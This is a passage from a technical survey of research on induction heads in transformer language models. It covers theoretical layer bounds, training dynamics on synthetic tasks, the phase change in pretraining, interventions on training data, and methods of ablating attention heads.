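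0 **1** ? **0** 0 **1** 0 **1** ?

The token after the earlier "?" is 0, so the model's last output tells Bob the second bit.

To calculate that output, Bob needs each head's weighted average over the whole sequence. Alice's tokens contribute one sum to the top of this fraction and one to the bottom. She can work out both without knowing *i*, because the score of a bit doesn't depend on the marker before it. She sends the sums, and Bob adds the contributions of his own tokens. With *h* heads, vectors of *m* numbers and *p* bits of precision, the length of her message is at most *Chmp* bits for some constant *C*. It can't be shorter than *k* bits, and the sequence has *n* = 2*k* + 1 tokens, so

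$$
hmp\;\ge\;\frac{n-1}{2C}
$$

A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and precision that grows with the logarithm of *n*. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a similar limit for recognising correctly nested brackets, which a small one-layer model also can't do for long inputs.

The bound holds for any way of computing the queries, keys, values and final output, so adding an MLP layer after the attention layer would not lower it. But it describes how *hmp* must grow with input length, and in real models *hmp* may be far above the bound. The one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues had 12 heads, a width of 768 and inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, their *hmp* is about 147,000, far more than the bound requires, so the theorem alone does not explain why those models had no induction heads.

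*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough when the next token depends on any fixed number of preceding tokens. An earlier construction needed three layers with one head each.

More depth helps when a task chains several lookups together. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) give the example baebcabebdea in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. The final "a" leads back to an earlier "a", which "b" follows. The second lookup goes from that "b" to the previous "b", which "c" follows, so the two-step answer is "c". For *k* lookups, ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers are enough, rather than about *k*. Once each position stores where its own lookup leads, the next layer can follow two of these links at once, the layer after it four, and so on.

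Sanford and colleagues trained models of two to six layers on up to 16 lookups, with inputs 100 tokens long made up of four different tokens. The six-layer model handled 16 lookups, the five-layer model 8 and the four-layer model 4, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns also resembled the intermediate steps of the construction. It is less certain that this many layers are necessary, because the proof that depth must grow with log *k* relies on an unproved conjecture about parallel computing and applies only to models of limited width.

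### Counting tokens and counting pairs

Natural text seldom repeats itself exactly, so a useful predictor has to weigh several earlier continuations. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues studied this in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) using Markov chains, random processes in which the next token depends only on the current one. They drew a new chain for every training sequence, usually with two or three possible tokens, so a model could not memorise the probabilities and had to estimate them from the sequence.

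Given the context a b a c a b a, a model that ignores it gives each token the same probability of coming next. A model that counts single tokens finds four a's among seven and favours "a". A better method looks only at the tokens that followed earlier a's, which were "b" twice and "c" once.

| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Single-token (unigram) counts | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
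| Pair (bigram) counts | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Pair counts, with 1 added to each | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

If all chains are equally likely beforehand, the last row is the best estimate, apart from a small correction for the first token. The added 1s matter less as the context grows.

An induction head can do this counting by attending equally to every token that followed an earlier "a". Its average is then two parts "b" to one part "c". Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. Two-layer attention-only models learned it and came close to the best possible loss. Their attention showed the two steps of the induction circuit. A one-layer model did not reach this solution.

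The two-layer models went through the first three rows of the table in order. They began with uniform predictions, moved quickly to single-token counts, and stayed there for a long time before moving to pair counts during a second rapid drop in the loss. The researchers confirmed this by measuring, throughout training, how far the models' predictions were from those of each method.

They suspected that the simpler method delayed learning of the better one. When they trained models on chains chosen so that single-token counts carried no information, the long plateau disappeared and learning was much faster, even when they tested the models on the original chains.

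A simplified model suggests why. It has one matrix for the matching in the second layer and one number for each distance the first layer can look back. The first training step pushes the second layer towards matching identical tokens, but it pushes the first layer towards looking at the current token and gives no special weight to the previous one. A first layer that looks at the current token, combined with a second layer that treats all tokens alike, is the single-token method. The gradient favours the previous token only at the second step, when the second layer has begun to match identical tokens.

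The simplified model also predicted that the first layer would briefly attend more to tokens any odd number of positions back, although only a distance of one is useful. The researchers then found the same pattern in real transformers, which supports their account. However, the simplified model spent little or no time predicting from single-token counts, so it does not reproduce the long plateau.

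*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) criticises the study for assuming unlimited training data and for not testing the models on a different distribution of chains. The second criticism is only partly fair, since the experiment on the plateau used several distributions. The first matters more for language models, because a model trained on finite text can memorise some of what it would otherwise have to infer from the context.

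### Why induction heads appear suddenly

Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, set up a task that a model can solve in two ways. Each prompt contains eight labelled items, followed by another item whose label the model must give. The model can memorise the label for each class of items, or it can find the matching item in the prompt and copy its label. Having many classes, and repeating a class within a prompt, favoured copying. When a few classes were common and many were rare, as with words in a language, the model learned both methods.

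With 32 possible labels, a random guess is right about 3 per cent of the time. The model first learned to pick one of the eight labels in the prompt, which raises this to 12.5 per cent. After this slow phase its accuracy jumped to 100 per cent, just as the previous-token and induction patterns appeared in its attention. Reddy reproduced the jump with only two adjustable numbers in the attention layers: *β*, the first layer's preference for the previous token, and *α*, the strength of the match in the second. In a simplified version of this model, the share of attention that reaches the right label among *N* pairs is

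$$
\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N},\qquad y=\alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+N}
$$

With *N* = 8 and *α* = 0, this share is 0.06 however good the first layer is. With *α* = 5 and *β* = 0 it is 0.10, and with both at 5 it is 0.88. The share therefore rises substantially only when both parts improve. A third number, which measures how well the final classifier tells the labels apart, grows during the slow phase and makes it useful to improve the other two.

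When Reddy removed the slow phase by putting every possible label in each prompt, only two of six training runs found the copying solution. A crude early strategy thus helped in this task but hindered learning in the Markov chain task. Judging by the simplified models, this may be because picking any label from the prompt trains the classifier, which the induction head also needs, while counting single tokens trains the first layer to attend to the wrong position.

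In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened during training to find which parts of the circuit are responsible for the jump in learning. Their prompts each contained two labelled examples, with images of handwritten characters as items. Their method, clamping, holds some of the model's internal values at what a finished circuit would produce while the rest of the model learns as usual. If the remaining part then learns smoothly, it probably doesn't cause a jump of its own.

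Clamping only the first layer's attention to the previous token left the jump much as before. Clamping everything the first layer contributes made the jump sharper, shortening it from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. The researchers identified three parts that each learn fairly smoothly on their own: copying the previous token forward, matching the query to that copy, and copying the chosen label to the output. The experiments did not establish a fixed order among them, but they did link certain delays to specific parts. More classes of items slowed the matching, and more labels slowed the copying to the output.

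The trained models also had more induction heads than the task required. Accuracy was about 98 per cent after ablating the strongest head, and also after ablating all the others in its layer instead. Each head could learn the task alone, but more slowly. Ablating heads one at a time would have suggested that most of them did nothing.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, do derive an order for a simpler version of the item-and-label task. Their two-layer model concatenates its layers' outputs, whereas an ordinary transformer adds them. When each item is described by *D* numbers, the model has 28*D*² weights, but they prove that training can change these in only 19 independent ways, whatever the value of *D*.

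The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the items in the same way leaves the distribution of the training data unchanged, so the average gradient can't depend on any particular direction. Each block of a weight matrix must therefore be zero or a combination of at most two fixed matrices, which leaves 19 free multipliers. The argument requires all weights to start at zero and every training step to use the average over all possible data.

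In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large. The previous-token number makes each label attend to its item, the matching number matches the query to the stored item, and the output number sends the retrieved label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed slightly faster. They proved that in this reduced model the output number grows first, then the matching number, and then the previous-token number.

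The order follows from how strong the learning signal is for each part. An untrained attention layer averages over the whole prompt, so with *N* pairs the right label makes up about 1/*N* of its output. That is enough for the output number to grow in time proportional to *N*. The matching number depends on a second signal, also about 1/*N*, from the untrained first layer, so it takes time proportional to *N*². The previous-token number follows soon after. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the induction head take about four times as long to form. The proof assumes that all the vectors are perpendicular and that the query always matches the last pair, conditions that are far from those in real text.

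In all these accounts, the jump occurs because several parts depend on one another. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) report that a single head can also change abruptly. They studied only the previous-token half of the induction circuit, in a one-layer model trained to output the token before each position. They used theory to calculate which attention pattern is most probable, given the training data and a preference for small weights. The two main possibilities were attending evenly to all positions and copying the previous token. With ordinary softmax attention, the more probable pattern switched from even attention to copying at about 300 training sequences, and the loss dropped sharply. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, copying developed gradually.

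Trained models matched both predictions closely. The jump here occurs as the amount of data changes, while the other studies describe jumps over training time, so the results don't contradict the smooth parts that Singh and colleagues found. Lavie and colleagues leave for future work whether the switch stays abrupt once a second layer depends on the copy.

### When the answer is not in the prompt

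To produce "chien" in the earlier translation prompt, a model has to recognise the task from the examples and supply the answer from its weights. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, built an artificial version with three tasks, each with its own random assignment of labels to the same 64 classes of items. A prompt contains four item-label pairs from one task, followed by an item not among them for the model to label.

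A two-layer model with one head per layer learned this in three sudden steps. In the first, both layers attended only to the query item. The model had memorised the item's label in each task but couldn't tell which task applied, and was right 30 to 40 per cent of the time. In the second, the first layer also attended to the labels in the prompt, and accuracy rose to about 75 per cent. In the third, the first layer joined each label to its item, as a previous-token head does, the second layer read these pairs, and accuracy reached 100 per cent.

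It may seem strange that labels alone can help. To see how, suppose there are two tasks and each uses every label once. The query item then has two possible answers. If one of them already appears in the prompt, it belongs to another item in the current task, so the other must be right. With *K* items and four examples, this happens with probability 4/(*K* − 1), and guessing in the remaining cases gives an accuracy of

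$$
\frac12+\frac{2}{K-1}
$$

which is 79 per cent for 8 items and 56 per cent for 32. Models that Minegishi and colleagues restricted to this kind of attention came very close to the predicted values. The circuit also offers a possible explanation for an earlier finding, that language models often do almost as well when the labels in a prompt are random. A model that uses the set of labels without checking which item each belongs to would lose little from shuffling them.

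With two heads in each layer, accuracy rose smoothly, although attention within individual heads still changed abruptly. A model can therefore change suddenly inside even when its loss curve is smooth. The researchers also examined GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model, on film reviews with two labelled examples. Labels attended to their reviews mostly in the early layers, and the final token attended to the labels in later ones. This pattern fits the third phase, but the test averaged attention over all the heads in a layer and did not alter the model. It therefore doesn't show whether the same circuit is at work or how it relates to function vector heads.

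### Gradient descent inside the prompt

Another account says that attention layers learn from the prompt's examples much as training learns from data. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, developed it for linear regression, where each example gives an input *x* and an output *y*, and the model must predict the output for a new input *x_q*. Suppose one wanted to fit a linear rule *y* = *w* · *x* by gradient descent, starting from *w* = 0. With step size *η*, one step on the squared error gives

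$$
w=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad w\cdot x_q=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)
$$

The second expression is also the output of a linear attention head with *x_q* as its query, the inputs *xᵢ* as its keys and the outputs *yᵢ* as its values, so the head doesn't have to store *w*.

For example, suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, so the true rule is *y* = 2*x*, and the query is 3. With *η* = 0.1, one step gives *w* = 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1 and a prediction of 3. The remaining errors on the two examples are 1 and 2. A second layer can use these errors as the new outputs and add 0.1 × (1 + 4) × 3 = 1.5, for a prediction of 4.5. Further layers would bring it closer to 6. Von Oswald and colleagues found that linear attention layers trained on such problems behaved almost exactly like this construction.

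The gradient-descent result assumes that attention has no softmax, that the model trains only on regression problems, and that each token contains both an input and its output. If the input and output arrive as separate tokens, an earlier layer must first join them with a previous-token head, as in the induction circuit. An induction head then selects matching examples, while the regression head combines all the examples into a rule.

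There are good reasons to doubt that pretrained language models learn from examples in a prompt by gradient descent. Lavie and colleagues show theoretically that linear and softmax attention can learn the same task quite differently, so a result for one may not hold for the other. The effect of random labels is also hard to reconcile with gradient descent, which should learn a useless rule from them. In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) add that the order of examples affects language models' answers but would not affect a gradient step on all the examples at once. They also found that prompting LLaMA-7B, an open-weight language model, with examples changed its predictions in different ways from training it on them.

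Models may still use something like gradient descent for some prompts, especially numerical ones. But a model can produce the same predictions as gradient descent by another method, so a claim about mechanism needs evidence about what the layers compute. Edelman and colleagues also point out that regression prompts, which consist of input-output pairs, represent only few-shot learning. The tendency to predict late tokens better than early ones also appears in text with no such pairs.

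### From artificial tasks to natural text

The lower bounds apply to natural text as well as artificial sequences, since they cover every possible setting of the weights. Results about training transfer less well. Most of these tasks give the model only one way to reach a low loss, while on ordinary text it can lower its loss by learning grammar, memorising facts and copying, all at the same time. Small changes to the set-up can also matter. For example, Reddy suggests that the slow phase might be unnecessary in language models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, because their output layer would be partly in place from the start. Larger models might also use different mechanisms altogether.

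The small models provide predictions specific enough to test. If the analysis by Muşat and colleagues carries over to language models, induction heads should appear later when the useful match lies further back in the training text. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary may also delay them, by making the copying step harder. One can vary the match distance and vocabulary size when training a language model on real text, and save copies of the model during training to see when the heads appear.

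## Watching and altering the training of language models

Olsson and colleagues examined copies of 34 language models saved at different stages of training. They found that induction heads form suddenly, early in training, just as the models become much better at using earlier text. From this and other evidence, they argued that induction heads do much more than copy repeated phrases. Later researchers tested parts of this claim by changing the training so that induction heads formed earlier, in greater numbers or hardly at all.

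### The general induction-head hypothesis

The hypothesis is that induction heads, or circuits that work similarly, carry out most of the in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning here means the drop in loss from earlier to later tokens in the context, not few-shot learning.

The circuits can match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Suppose a text contains A\* and then B\*, and the current token A resembles A\*. A head that performs fuzzy induction attends to B\* and raises the logit of a token B that resembles it. If A\* and B\* are English words and A is a French one, such a head could help to translate, and Olsson and colleagues found heads that seemed to do so. The hypothesis would be hard to believe without fuzzy matching, since most text is not literal repetition.

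"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes its evidence as preliminary and indirect. It rates the strength of that evidence separately for the claims that induction heads do some in-context learning and that they do most of it.

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
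| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence graded as causal comes mainly from removing heads from small trained models. Olsson and colleagues had no such experiments for large models, so their case for those models depends mostly on what happens during training.

### The phase change

The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs. Olsson and colleagues trained them on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 copies of each during training. The larger models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, with about 15 saved copies each.

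In the models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) during a short stretch of training, then stayed there. Olsson and colleagues put this stretch at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, though they also give a range of 1 to 3 billion for the small models.

Induction heads formed during the same stretch of training. Olsson and colleagues detected them with an induction score, the share of a head's attention that goes where an ideal induction head would attend on repeated random tokens. The training loss also had a visible bump, where it briefly fell more steeply than before or after. One-layer models had no bump and no induction heads, and their token-loss difference stayed small. The researchers called the whole event a phase change.

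The models' predictions changed as they would if the models had begun copying earlier text. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they became much better at finishing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This mistake is stronger evidence of copying than the improvement is, because simply getting better at English would not explain it.

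The result does not depend on the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens. Before the phase change, the loss largely stopped falling around the 50th token of a text, but after the phase change it kept falling well beyond that token.

Oddly, however, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model end up with nearly the same token-loss difference. The large model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, which the measure excludes. Few-shot accuracy generally improves with model size, so the token-loss difference, which hardly changes with size, must miss much of a model's few-shot ability.

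### What else could explain the coincidence

Olsson and colleagues listed several reasons for caution, including that they had few saved copies of the large models. Each copy came after twice as many training steps as the one before. For most of these models, the copies nearest the window were at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so two changes a billion tokens apart could easily look simultaneous.

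A more serious possibility is that induction heads and better in-context learning have a common cause. The phase change may be when a model first learns to compose heads in different layers. Induction heads would then form together with many other mechanisms that need composition, and those might produce much of the improvement in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues thought this was the most compelling alternative for large models, which have more heads available for such mechanisms.

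The constant token-loss difference after the phase change could also hide later developments. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving, so the model has to improve at the 500th too to keep the gap at 0.4, and it may use new mechanisms to do so. The evidence is therefore stronger for the end of the phase change than for a fully trained model.

The 34 models are also not fully independent. Apart from those in a check with a different dataset, all models trained on the same data saw it in the same order, and each was trained only once. The learning rate of the small models was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, a period that overlaps with their phase change. That rise can't fully explain the phase change, because the one-layer models followed the same schedule and had none.

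### Smeared keys

To get beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. In their "smeared key" models, no earlier layer has to supply the previous token, because each head *h* mixes the keys of neighbouring tokens directly:

$$
\tilde k^h_j=\sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j+\bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k^h_{j-1}
$$

Here *k*ⱼ is the ordinary key at position *j*, α is a learned number, and the function σ turns α into a fraction between 0 and 1. If α is −3, the fraction is about 0.05, so the key consists of 5 per cent of the current token's key and 95 per cent of the previous one's. In the sequence A B C A, the key at B is then mostly A's key. The last A therefore attends to B, and the head copies B as usual, but within one layer.

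If induction heads are the main cause of the improvement, a one-layer model with smeared keys should have a phase change, and deeper models might have theirs earlier. If they are one cause among several, part of the improvement should shift and the rest should come at the usual time. In the experiment, the one-layer model had a phase change, and the two-layer model had one earlier than an ordinary model trained the same way.

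This is better evidence than the coincidence in time, because the researchers changed one thing and saw the heads and the token-loss difference change together. The one-layer result also answers the objection about composition, at least for that model, which has no earlier attention layer to compose with. But smeared keys help with any pattern that depends on two neighbouring tokens, so the change does not isolate induction perfectly. Olsson and colleagues reported the experiment only for one- and two-layer models. They concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but rated the experiment as weak evidence about large models.

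*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to models of up to 19 billion parameters, with heads that can mix the previous token into the values as well as the keys. On artificial text full of repeated pairs, a one-layer model with this change learned induction faster than an ordinary two-layer model. It was no better at memorising fixed three-token sequences, so the benefit was fairly specific. Xu and colleagues report that the large models also performed better or learned faster than ordinary ones. These gains don't show that induction heads caused them, and general benchmarks can't determine whether those heads account for most in-context learning.

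For large models, Olsson and colleagues ultimately relied on continuity with small ones. Measurements of small and large models follow similar curves through the phase change, and the researchers asked why no difference shows up if the mechanism is different in large models. They admitted that this is an argument by analogy. It also depends on how good the measurements are, and a score that barely differs between a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters may well fail to detect a change of mechanism.

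### Predicting when the heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied what determines the timing. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text each, and added six public models from the Pythia series, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they estimated the point at which the highest induction score of any head begins its steep rise. Over 35 models, the number of training updates before this point was close to

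$$
U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}
$$

where *B* is the batch size, the number of text chunks that the model processes in each update, and *C* is the context length, the number of tokens in a chunk. With 16 chunks of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With Pythia's settings, 1,024 chunks of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Larger updates thus bring the heads earlier when one counts updates but later when one counts tokens. Doubling the batch size saves 23 per cent of the updates and costs 55 per cent more text.

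The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the relationship on four fifths of the models and tested it on the rest, where it usually explained 80 to 90 per cent of the variation. Adding model size to the formula did not improve it. The Pythia models are a good check on this because they share a batch size and context length but differ in size by a factor of about 100.

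These results make it less surprising that the small models in the Olsson study all formed induction heads in the same window. The models used the same context length and the same number of tokens per update, so the formula predicts the same starting point for all of them, whatever their depth. But for their updates of about a million tokens, in chunks of 8,192, it predicts induction heads after about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the reported 1 to 3 billion. The formula was fitted to models trained on shorter chunks, and the slow increase in the learning rate may have delayed the heads. The formula also predicts only when the heads begin to form, not the whole window.

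The formula omits the learning rate, which may be important. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports that the ability to copy from the context appeared abruptly at about 15 billion tokens, long after the training loss had levelled off, at around 5 billion. Three models with different batch sizes acquired it after about 38,000 updates each, and the paper suggests that the learning rate and the number of updates together determine when it appears. Under the formula, larger batches should have needed fewer updates. Part of the discrepancy may come from measuring whether the model copies correctly instead of where a head attends. But when Aoyama and colleagues measured copying accuracy, batch size had an even stronger effect, so the results still conflict.

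Aoyama and colleagues point out that in natural text, a longer context has several effects at once. It makes the right match harder to find, but it also contains more repeated pairs and gives the model more tokens per update. The last two effects seem to have been stronger in their experiments. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads never formed. These competing effects could explain why the result appears to conflict with the small-model analysis by Muşat and colleagues, in which more pairs in the prompt delay induction heads.

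To find out which repetitions lead to induction heads, researchers generated text from the token-pair statistics of real English while controlling the frequency and reliability of repetition. Frequency is how often a token that appeared earlier, followed by some other token, appears again. Reliability is how often the same token then follows it again. A text with frequency 0.9 and reliability 0.1 contains as many repeated pairs as one with frequency 0.1 and reliability 0.9, but only the second produced induction heads. This makes sense because an induction head would usually raise the logit of the wrong token in the first text.

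Near the boundary, at frequency 0.1 and reliability 0.3, induction heads formed only when a few words were very common, most were rare, and words fell into groups with similar neighbours. Natural language has all of these properties.

Models whose induction heads formed earlier were not always better. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a fixed amount of training text, increasing the batch size up to 64 made the heads form earlier and lowered the final loss, but increasing it beyond 64 raised the final loss. Aoyama and colleagues did not test whether models whose heads form earlier end up with different in-context learning abilities.

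### Adding copying to the training data

If repeated pairs of tokens produce induction heads, changing how much those pairs count in training should change the heads. Wang and Murfet (2026) tested this in *Patterning*, using a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters. They first estimated how each head would respond if a given training token counted slightly more. One of the main patterns in these estimates linked the induction circuit to tokens that complete a repeated pair. They then retrained the model with different weights on the tokens that scored highest on this pattern, using four random starts for each weight.

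When these tokens were given zero weight, almost no induction heads formed. When their weight was doubled or quadrupled, the heads formed sooner and had higher induction scores. The ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with fourfold weight often had three. The pattern also contrasted repeated pairs with word endings, so it was not purely about repetition. Still, the experiment shows that the training data can control the circuit. It does not show what a larger model gains from having more of this circuit.

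Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, looked at the gain directly. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters with Bi-Induct, a method that inserts short copying exercises into ordinary text. Each exercise is a sequence of 20 random tokens, repeated once. At the start of training, an exercise came before half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or mixed the two directions. All models of a given size were trained with the same amount of computation.

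The exercises' effect on the heads varied with model size. In the two smaller models, strong induction heads were slightly more numerous and appeared two or three layers lower than usual. Sabry and Belz say the method reliably increases induction activity, but their results at 1 billion parameters are less clear. At that size, the ordinary model had higher early peaks, and 12 of its selected heads had a positive score, compared with 6 in the best Bi-Induct model.

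Bi-Induct did not consistently improve few-shot performance. On 14 standard benchmarks the averages were almost equal, for example 24.2 for the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model and 24.3 for the best Bi-Induct version. These benchmarks are not very sensitive, since making the ordinary model almost eight times larger raised its average only from 22.7 to 24.2. The other test, 19 simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, is more informative. The models differed little at the two smaller sizes, but at 1 billion parameters the ordinary model was clearly best.

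Sabry and Belz then removed the 2 per cent of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the 19 tasks. It also gives perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss on ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Measure | Training | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
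|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing induction heads | Natural text only | −22.6% | −14.6% | −19.5% |
| | With copying exercises | −4.9% | −10.3% | −14.5% |
| Removing random heads | Natural text only | +17.0% | −4.2% | −4.0% |
| | With copying exercises | +7.3% | +3.8% | −2.6% |
| Perplexity | Natural text only | 21.8 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| | With copying exercises | 25.8 | 17.9 | 14.9 |

Removing induction heads hurt performance more in the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that a mechanism can be present without being "load-bearing" (necessary for the model's performance). A high induction score shows only that a head can find repeated tokens. The model may have other heads that do the same job, or may solve the task in some other way.

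Removing random heads from the smallest model improved its accuracy by 17 per cent, so differences of a few points mean little. The copying exercises also replaced natural text and made the models worse at predicting it. Any benefit to few-shot learning would have had to outweigh that loss, and random tokens may be a poor way to teach the fuzzy matching that few-shot tasks need.

A model can also copy well with few induction heads if it has another way to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a separate component for copying. On random sequences repeated to a total length of 128 tokens, their transformer layers had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet the models with the copying component copied better. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how well a model copies unless one knows what else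 it can copy with.

### Training without copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (earlier titled *In-Context Learning Without Copying*). They trained models to predict only tokens that an induction head could not have predicted. Their method, Hapax, leaves a token out of the training loss if the pair it forms with the token before it has already occurred in the context. The model still reads every token. In "the cat saw the cat", the loss omits the second "cat" but includes the second "the".

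This removed 31.7 per cent of the tokens from the loss. Şahin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Hapax model this way on 41.7 billion tokens, alongside an ordinary model with the same settings. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy in repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and that head developed gradually, without a phase change.

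Having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause the Hapax model's low accuracy in repeating random sequences. After 5,000 updates, its accuracy was 13.3 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model. A third model, trained with just as many tokens left out at random, reached 93.5 per cent.

Şahin and colleagues then gave the models 34 few-shot tasks whose answers normally have to come from the weights, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries and their capitals. Each prompt had five examples. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. They therefore ran a second version in which the right answer never appeared in the examples.

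| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary, answer may appear | Hapax, answer may appear | Ordinary, answer never appears | Hapax, answer never appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |

Few-shot learning persisted despite the loss of most copying. When the answer never appeared in the prompt, few-shot learning developed at about the same time in both models. Function vector heads also formed in the Hapax model and remained important for these few-shot tasks. A comparison of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

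The Hapax model's higher scores in the last column may come from avoiding earlier answers rather than from being better at the tasks. Whenever a token in its training text had occurred before, the next token counted towards the loss only if it had not followed any of the earlier occurrences. Copying was therefore always wrong on the tokens that counted, so training favoured avoiding it. Of the model's ten heads with the highest induction scores, six lowered the logit of the token that an induction head would copy, compared with two in the ordinary model. Avoiding earlier answers helps when the right answer is never among them and hurts when it often is, which is the pattern in the tasks on whole sentences.

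The token-loss difference behaved differently from few-shot accuracy. It rose suddenly in the ordinary model, as Olsson and colleagues had found, but got worse during training in the Hapax model. Şahin and colleagues then measured it only on texts where neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied from an earlier pair. On these texts the ordinary model showed no sudden rise, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The jump in the original measure therefore seems to come mostly from literal copying. This supports a close link between induction heads and the phase change, but greatly weakens the case for treating the phase change as the start of in-context learning in general.

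Some induction remained in the Hapax model, perhaps because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word. Later heads need little training to make some use of the information that previous-token heads provide. When Şahin and colleagues fed the output of a trained layer with previous-token heads into an untrained model, the highest induction score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

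Hapax also removes only exact repeats, so it leaves fuzzy induction largely untouched. A stricter version also left out pairs of tokens with similar embeddings, such as "National" with and without a space before it, and omitted 52.5 per cent of tokens in total. The resulting model was 89 per cent less accurate than the ordinary one at repeating random sequences. On tasks where the answer never appeared in the prompt, it still did better than the ordinary model on 16 of the 26 that showed a clear difference. But similar embeddings are a crude test for the resemblances that a deep model can represent, such as that between a word and its translation or between two examples of the same task. Heads that match on those resemblances could still account for much of the few-shot learning in both models.

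## Removing attention heads from trained models

Removing attention heads from a trained model tests which heads it relies on, whereas experiments on training show what a model can learn without a certain kind of head. Researchers can remove heads from any model whose weights are public, but the result depends on what replaces the missing output and how the rest of the model responds.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

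Ablation can set a head's output to zero (zero ablation), set it to its average over a set of reference texts (mean ablation), or replace it with the head's output on one other text (resample ablation). Suppose a head writes 6 in some direction of the residual stream on the prompt of interest, 4 on average and 1 on a randomly chosen text. Zero ablation then reduces the head's contribution in that direction by 6, mean ablation by 2 and resample ablation by 5.

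Zero ablation can damage predictions for reasons unrelated to the prompt, because later layers may have come to depend on the head's usual output. It can also make a helpful head look harmful. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M that raised the logit of the right answer on some tokens. On some of these tokens, zeroing the head raised that logit further, because the change affected the final layer normalisation.

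Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a head's output, but its effect depends on which reference texts are averaged. A head that represents the task "translate into French" writes nearly the same vector on every French translation prompt. If the average comes from such prompts, it still contains the task, and the ablation removes almost nothing. If the average comes from many different tasks, the ablation removes most of the French task information.

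Resample ablation substitutes an output that the model really produced on another text, but this output carries information about that text and can push the prediction in an arbitrary direction. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) therefore used replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation. On average, these removed nearly all of a layer's direct contribution to the answer, but the effects of single replacements varied widely. A replacement from a text with the same answer would also remove too little of that contribution.

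Researchers must also decide how much of the model's later computation the removal can affect. In their published results, Olsson and colleagues zeroed a head's output but kept the attention patterns of all later heads as they were in the intact model. As in the test of virtual heads, this leaves Q- and K-composition in place. A previous-token head can therefore look unimportant in such a test, because it mainly affects where an induction head attends.

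### Induction heads in small models

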